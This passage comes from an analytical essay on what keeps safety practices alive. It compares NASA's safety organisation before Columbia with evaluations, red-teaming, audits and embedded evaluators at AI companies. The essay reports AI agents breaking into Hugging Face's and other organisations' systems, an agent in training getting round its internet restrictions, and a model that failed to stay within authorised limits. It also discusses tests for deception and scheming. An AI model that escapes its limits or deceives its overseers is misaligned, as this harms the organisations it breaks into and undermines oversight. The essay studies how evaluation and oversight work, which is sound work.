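| Flight readiness process | An independent check before launch | The shuttle programme controlled both the engineering and the safety work |
| Inspections | Government inspectors would check the contractors' work | NASA cut mandatory inspection points by more than half |

Money was one source of pressure. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board calculated that the shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, while NASA's whole budget lost 13%. From 1994, the White House budget office required NASA to cover overspending on the International Space Station from its human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

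The shuttle workforce fell by 42%, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and the number of NASA's own employees in the programme fell by 55%. These figures cover all shuttle workers, but the board also found that NASA had eliminated safety posts and that careers in safety had lost prestige. A 1996 contract transferred much of the responsibility for safety to a private company. NASA moved from "oversight", in which its staff inspected the work closely, towards "insight", in which they relied more on reviews and statistics.

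The schedule added to the pressure because the space station needed the shuttle for crew changes and new parts, so a late launch delayed the station too. This production pressure works against safety because people notice a missed date immediately, while a skipped check may never lead to harm. During Columbia's last flight, engineers assessing the foam strike wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers had decided that foam was a maintenance problem before anyone began the analysis, and they did not authorise the pictures.

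Managers also had a reassuring record of 87 safe missions between the shuttle's return to flight in 1988 and Columbia's last launch. In 2001 a NASA official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. If each flight had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would be about 42%. With a fifth of that risk, it would be about 84%, so the record was only twice as likely with the claimed improvement as without it.

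Warnings were hard to judge for the same reason. In 1994, NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, dismissed the claim that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety as "a bunch of crap". People who want to protect their budgets do have a motive to make that claim, and a few more safe flights would not have shown whether it was true.

Outside reviews had criticised NASA's safety organisation in 1990, 1999 and 2002, so the board's account of its weakness does not rest on hindsight. However, the board worked backwards from the accident, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were. The case also cannot show that a stronger safety office would have saved Columbia.

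Organisations can sustain a practice despite production pressure. Many Ugandan clinics, though short of resources, kept the HIV programme going from 2004 to 2014 by adapting it to local conditions. Nurses and pharmacists took over some of the doctors' work, so the clinics could continue treatment without finding more doctors.

### Independence and the power to stop

Reviewers who depend on a programme for money have a reason to avoid offending its managers. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. It recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced.

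But NASA also had more independent reviewers. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. In November 1996, as the new contract took effect, the panel concluded that efforts to streamline the shuttle programme had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, another team warned that NASA was using past success to justify taking more risk. Independent reviewers could still miss problems, and they had no power to make NASA fix the ones they found.

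In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent safety body the power to stop any launch. It likened launch certification to a lock with three keys, one each for NASA, the contractor and the safety body. The board thought the plan imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt preparations or intervene after launch.

NASA already had a rule that supposedly gave every employee the power to stop work, but such a right has little effect if using it means challenging one's superiors with incomplete evidence. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the US Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE, which limited how deep a submarine could dive and how it could manoeuvre until it had passed an independent certification. Engineers with doubts did not have to stop anything, because the people who wanted to go deeper had to show that it was safe. In contrast, the presidential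 commission found that before the Challenger accident, NASA had asked a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

The board cited SUBSAFE, the Navy's reactor programme and the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies Air Force rockets before launch, as examples of independent safety work. The Navy had operated reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The accident rate is therefore unlikely to exceed one in about 1,800 reactor-years, by a common statistical rule that divides three by the number of accident-free reactor-years. This is good evidence that the reactors are safe, but it does not show that independence is the reason. The board chose these programmes partly for their good records, so the comparison leaves out organisations that had independent reviewers and still suffered accidents.

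The figures for rockets have a similar weakness. Launches that the Aerospace Corporation verified for the Air Force failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. Independent checks may well have helped, but the Air Force may also have used more proven rockets or spent more on each launch.

### Competing causes or links in the feedback

A safety practice's benefits can sustain it only if somebody learns about them and has the money, staff and authority to respond. Conditions that help people respond are therefore part of the feedback in a functional explanation, though they can look like rival explanations. For example, if an inspection programme ends after its sponsor leaves, the departure seems to explain the ending whatever the inspections achieved. But the inspections may have been useful and lapsed because nobody else had the authority to act on their benefits.

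The evidence linking a practice's benefits to its survival is mixed. Several studies in the review by Zurynski and colleagues associated lasting programmes with good results that staff could see and heard about regularly, and a few found that poor or unseen results hindered programmes. Peterson and colleagues, however, followed five mental-health practices for eight years. Their paper, *Associations between implementation characteristics and evidence-based practice sustainment*, reports that leadership turnover appeared to matter, but the quality of implementation did not appear to predict which practices lasted. If better implementation helped patients more, the functional explanation implies that better-implemented practices should have been more likely to last. But implementation quality is only a rough guide to benefit, and managers may never have seen how patients fared.

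A protected budget can be part of how a safety practice's benefits sustain it, or it can be a rival explanation for why the practice persists. Suppose a refinery's charter guarantees $2 million a year for testing pressure valves, and the plant's managers cannot spend the money on anything else. Every five years, an outside panel checks how many dangerous faults the tests have found and whether staff repaired them. The panel renews the money only if the tests are still preventing failures. The tests then continue because they prevent failures, and the budget protects them from a manager who sees a clean record and concludes that they are unnecessary.

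If the charter renewed the money automatically, the tests would continue even after newer valves had made them pointless, so the budget alone would explain why they last. The two refineries would look the same until the tests stopped being useful.

A refinery's budget could also separately affect how much benefit testing brings and whether it persists, much as good management can. Refineries with enough money can hire skilled inspectors, who find more faults, and can afford to keep testing regardless of how many faults the inspectors find.

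## Evaluations, red-teaming and release reviews at AI companies

No charter protects an AI company's testing budget, and the managers who pay for tests also decide when to launch. Many people the tests protect give the developer nothing in return, so any contingent support for testing has to come mainly from customers, insurers, governments, employees and outside evaluators.

### What developers get in return

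Customers could reward good tests by buying from the developers that run them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, and expect developers that pass rigorous audits to win contracts, particularly with governments and regulated industries. But customers can respond only to differences they can see. Brundage and colleagues report that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access to models than ordinary users did, and public accounts of tests often left out the methods. A bank choosing a chatbot could hardly tell whether a developer's tests had become less demanding since the previous year.

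A company that controls access to customers can set its own standard for the products it lets through. One of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed worked on an app for trying on make-up and clothes. Its early test results fell short of what Apple required for its app store. This put a lot of pressure on the company, because Apple could keep the app out until the results improved. Frontier developers mostly sell access to their models directly, so nobody can block their releases in quite this way.

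Some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, which limits how much cover insurers could withdraw. Brundage and colleagues mention a proposed underwriting standard that would take audits into account, so that businesses building on audited models could get better terms. Those businesses might then prefer audited developers, an indirect return of the kind Gouldner allowed for. This return would depend on a developer's safety only to the extent that the audit's result did.

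Governments mainly give developers test findings. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. An institute could stop helping a developer that ignored its findings, but it would lose early access to that developer's new models. Governments can also punish developers, for example by suing them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described 80 incidents as showing a loss of control. The threat of a lawsuit makes tests more valuable to a developer if they prevent incidents, but the suit itself comes after the incidents have happened.

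Employees know better than any outsider whether test results still affect decisions, and developers depend on their labour, but speaking up can be risky for them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Leaving may have more effect than complaining. CNBC also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development after researchers had left the company and voiced fears about the technology. Those fears concerned the technology as a whole, so we do not know whether better tests would have kept anyone from leaving.

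Outside evaluators give AI companies expertise and credibility in return for access and sometimes money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an explicit exchange of this kind. The participating companies let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, test their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and see non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, then published its conclusions after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

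An evaluator could refuse to put its name to an evaluation with no real substance, and the developer would then lose some credibility. But the evaluator would lose its access, and the developer could look for a less demanding one. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts have raised this concern about independence, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

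### How red-teamers describe their work

The interview study by Ren and colleagues shows in more detail how testing can lose its effect inside a company. The researchers interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). They recruited participants through professional and social networks and through introductions from earlier participants. The main interviews averaged 46 minutes, and the researchers grouped the responses into themes. Five participants were university researchers, and the others included company staff, contractors and people working on government projects. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

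Red-teaming often started late. Eleven participants described cases where it began after developers had built the software, and four described cases where it began just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a late launch. One contractor recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. When another participant's team found a basic weakness in a weather-prediction system, the company's leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop.

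Red teams were also small and junior. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team had four part-time interns. A participant in e-commerce thought that market leaders were able to care about security, while companies trying to catch up cared about avoiding mistakes and keeping users. If she is right, competition affects how much companies test, even when they all say they do.

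Rules helped in some ways but also narrowed the work. A participant who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them. He could do this faithfully and still miss any harm that did not involve a listed term. Rules also give most companies little reason to do better when regulators punish only the worst offender. The e-commerce engineer said her company would not be the least compliant, but "we'll aim to be the second least".

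Ren and colleagues interpret problems like these as decoupling, which fits both the keyword tests and the boss who wanted the defenders to win. The study cites earlier research by Ali and others on ethics work at technology companies, which found similar gaps. Companies prioritised launches over ethics, ethics was hard to express in their metrics, and reorganisations broke up working relationships and erased institutional memory.

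A team testing an AI therapy system arranged for counsellors to help users who became distressed during the tests. The team regarded this as its duty, while some others described an empty routine.

We cannot estimate how common these problems are from seventeen interviews in one country, and the researchers did not check the accounts against company records. They also interviewed people at one point in time, so we cannot tell whether red-teaming at these organisations was getting stronger or weaker. The study is useful mainly because it shows how a company could go on red-teaming for years while its managers discourage the most important findings.

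### The argument for outside assessment

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why developers' own tests are not enough. People who work closely together can miss the same problems and stop voicing doubts. A developer also wants to launch quickly but has to judge whether its model is too dangerous to launch, so managers may press a safety team to narrow its tests or approve a model early.

Competition makes the second problem worse when customers cannot judge safety. Suppose two developers sell similar models at the same price. One spends $30 million on thorough tests, the other spends $3 million on a quick check, and both advertise rigorous testing. If customers can't see the difference, the careful developer is $27 million worse off. If an audit revealed the difference and brought the careful developer an extra $50 million in profit, that would more than cover the extra cost of testing.

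In this example, the audit gives the developer a contingent return for testing well only if the auditor judges the quality of the tests. An auditor who only checks that both developers ran tests would pass them both, and the careful one would again lose money by testing well. Audits can also hurt careful developers if no one else agrees to them, because the careful developers pay for audits and their rivals don't. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want wide participation.

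They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best anyone had achieved by January 2026, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the two highest levels.

Several of the paper's many authors work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they may gain from the proposal. But the paper also describes how financial auditors missed huge frauds when they got most of their income from a few large clients. AI evaluators could face a similar problem because there are few frontier developers. CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying "the problem, as always, is money" about who will pay for evaluators.

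### What internal tests can do

A developer's own staff can test a model during training and change the training if they find a problem. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development. Outside testing of final versions could therefore continue while more of the danger moved to a stage it never covered. Apollo Research sells evaluation services and has an interest in deeper access, but its point about timing holds whoever does the testing.

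Internal staff also have more time than outside investigators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days in total on site at OpenAI to investigate the July incident. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. People who work with the same systems all year could have checked more of it themselves.

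However, one participant told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the training suggests, and become less creative. Williams and Scurrell (2026) add in *The Watchtower Imperative* that internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals. A manipulative message that such a person spots at once may seem friendly to a child. Some harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, also build up over months, so no test before release would detect them. These are arguments rather than measurements, and an outside team of adult engineers would miss much the same problems.

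Brundage and colleagues accept that audits should complement internal tests, not replace them. An outsider can check a developer's claims only if the developer has already tested something.

### Testing since GPT-4

The public record of AI testing covers less than four years. Most of it comes from developers or from evaluators who depend on them for access, and OpenAI and Anthropic made nearly all the decisions described below. The record can suggest why testing persists, but it cannot establish that the benefits of testing are the reason.

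OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's independent testing of early versions of its models to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a firm called Pattern Labs as testers of a later model, o3. These testers had received both early versions and final release candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists outside tests of deception, cyberattacks, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that also drew on pre-release versions.

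Outside testing has lasted through several generations of OpenAI's models. We cannot calculate how consistently OpenAI does it, because that requires a list of every release, including those that no outsider tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. If outsiders tested four major OpenAI models but none of 20 updates, they would have tested 4 of 24 releases, or about 17%. Counting only the major models would give 100%.

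The tests may also have changed. Outsiders tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, which is harder than testing whether a model will answer a dangerous question. As with the shift conversations in Goodman and Dean's workplace, such a change is not necessarily a decline.

### Promises to act on the results

Developers have been less consistent about what they will do if a test goes badly. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also introduced regular Risk Reports, so Anthropic kept assessing risks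 and published more about them, but promised less about how it would respond.

Competition best explains this change, because the new condition concerns competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a similar allowance for what rivals do. But a written pledge does not always predict what a company will do. Anthropic paused releases in November 2026, nine months after weakening its pledge.

OpenAI stopped work more than once after incidents. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training, which the company announced on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses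 internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models. The second pause also covered evaluations in which those models used tools, so it temporarily stopped some testing as well as training.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal story, says the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This is the clearest case here of a test result stopping a release. However, OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, and the account comes from the press rather than the company's own documents.

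Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations during badly configured cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted outside cyber evaluations in response and has since resumed them. The tests had harmed the kind of people they were meant to protect. Stopping them to fix the problem and then resuming suggests that Anthropic wanted the tests to continue and was responding to the harm they caused, though it would also have had legal and reputational reasons to stop.

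### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same at his company. Both companies signed the White House accord later that month. Reuters reported that both companies, concerned about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as negotiations with the evaluators went on.

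Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can then tell the public whether it thinks the removal was justified.

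Other evaluators get less access. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval before publishing. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. However, a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot remove them, an important difference that the comparison leaves out.

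OpenAI moved more slowly and gave narrower access. In September it published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before findings were published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay can protect the public if criminals could exploit a flaw before it is fixed, but it can also give a company time to soften an embarrassing finding. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

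Their terms differ:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date. OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than METR had proposed in October.
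- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In HeadTopics' copy of the story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI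 replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. thezvi thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything. Mother Jones is harsher, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

Even the narrower terms allow much more work than before. Three people on site for six days can put in at most 18 days' work. Six people working full-time for four months, as Apollo Research plans, could put in about 500. Whether they find more will also depend on what OpenAI lets them see and whom it lets them question.

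Placing evaluators inside companies is too new for anyone to study its persistence. The first evidence will come when the pilots end. If benefits sustain the practice, OpenAI should be more willing to renew an assessor whose findings led to better safeguards, even if those findings embarrassed the company. OpenAI might instead prefer assessors who produce reassuring reports if reputation sustains the practice. One round of renewals will be weak evidence, because if OpenAI kept two of the four assessors at random, they would be the two with the mildest reports one time in six.

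### Competing explanations

The table gives the most likely explanation for each decision and evidence that could disprove it. "Benefit" means that the company responded to the protection a practice gave or to a danger a test revealed.

| Decision | Likeliest explanation so far | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps using outside testers, 2023–2026 | Benefit or reputation | Whether it still pays for tests when nobody will publish the results |
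| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Competition | Whether it restores the pledge once it has a clear lead |
| Anthropic halts and resumes outside cyber evaluations, summer 2026 | The incidents themselves | Whether it also stopped tests after mishaps that stayed private |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Public incidents, with a new internal failure in September | Whether similar failures before July led to pauses |
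| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Benefit, under public pressure | What it did with similar test results in quieter times |
| Both companies pledge embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Reputation and rivalry, after public incidents | Whether they renew the agreements after critical findings and once press attention fades |
| Anthropic pauses releases and delays training, November 2026 | Unclear | Whether safety results or a rival's launch determine when it resumes |

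Commercial rivalry gave Anthropic a reason to weaken its pledge in February. In September, rivalry over reputation may have had the opposite effect, since Altman matched Amodei's offer almost immediately. A developer can compete on safety only while customers, employees or politicians are paying attention, so rivalry over reputation may not last as long as commercial rivalry.

The order of events rules out some explanations. The White House accord of 29 September cannot explain Amodei's pledge of 12 September, although it may help explain why both companies carried on with their plans. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI was already completing contracts with assessors, so California's lawsuit in November cannot be why those negotiations began. The suit could still affect whether OpenAI continues after the pilots.

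Public pressure is hard to separate from benefit because the same incidents changed both. The July break-in showed OpenAI that its agents could escape their limits, which made better tests more valuable, but it also made the company look bad. Researchers could separate the two by comparing how a company responded to public and private failures of similar severity. If OpenAI paused training as often after private failures as after public ones, reputation would be a weaker explanation. This comparison would require internal records going back to before July 2026, which embedded evaluators might be able to see if their agreements allowed it.

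A company that pauses at great expense gives some evidence that it takes the danger seriously. But the pause may also be worth its cost if it prevents a ban or restores the trust of large customers. We can't tell from the expense alone which of these reasons motivated the managers.

### Laws and the White House accord

Legal requirements explain little of the record so far, but they may explain more in future. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. A simple comparison of testing before and after August would be misleading, because any change could also be a response to the Hugging Face incident, which happened only weeks earlier.

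Researchers could instead use differences in what the rules cover. Brundage and colleagues compared company policies with laws and found that the EU's code of practice for these models fully covers misuse by criminals, unintended behaviour and information security. It only partly covers harms that develop between people and AI, such as emotional dependence, and laws in California and New York don't cover those at all. If the European rules sustain testing, developers should keep up their tests for misuse more reliably than their tests for emotional dependence. Researchers would need to allow for the greater difficulty of testing for a harm that develops over months.

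Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so researchers can use 2027 to record what developers test, how often, and how they respond to bad results. Once the audits begin, researchers could check whether developers fix more problems or merely produce more documents. There may be no good comparison group, because a law in one state can change how a developer treats the same model everywhere. It would help to compare activities that the audits cover with similar activities at the same company that the audits do not cover.

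ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. The accord is voluntary, so a company can stop working with outside evaluators without breaking the law. It could therefore help test whether concern for reputation explains why companies keep using them. Companies that signed the accord mainly to reassure the public should lose interest in it as public attention fades, unless customers or insurers have by then begun to reward them for the results. Public pressure would be a poor explanation if a company kept its evaluators through a year of little public attention, gave them the same access after a critical report, and delayed a launch because of what they found.
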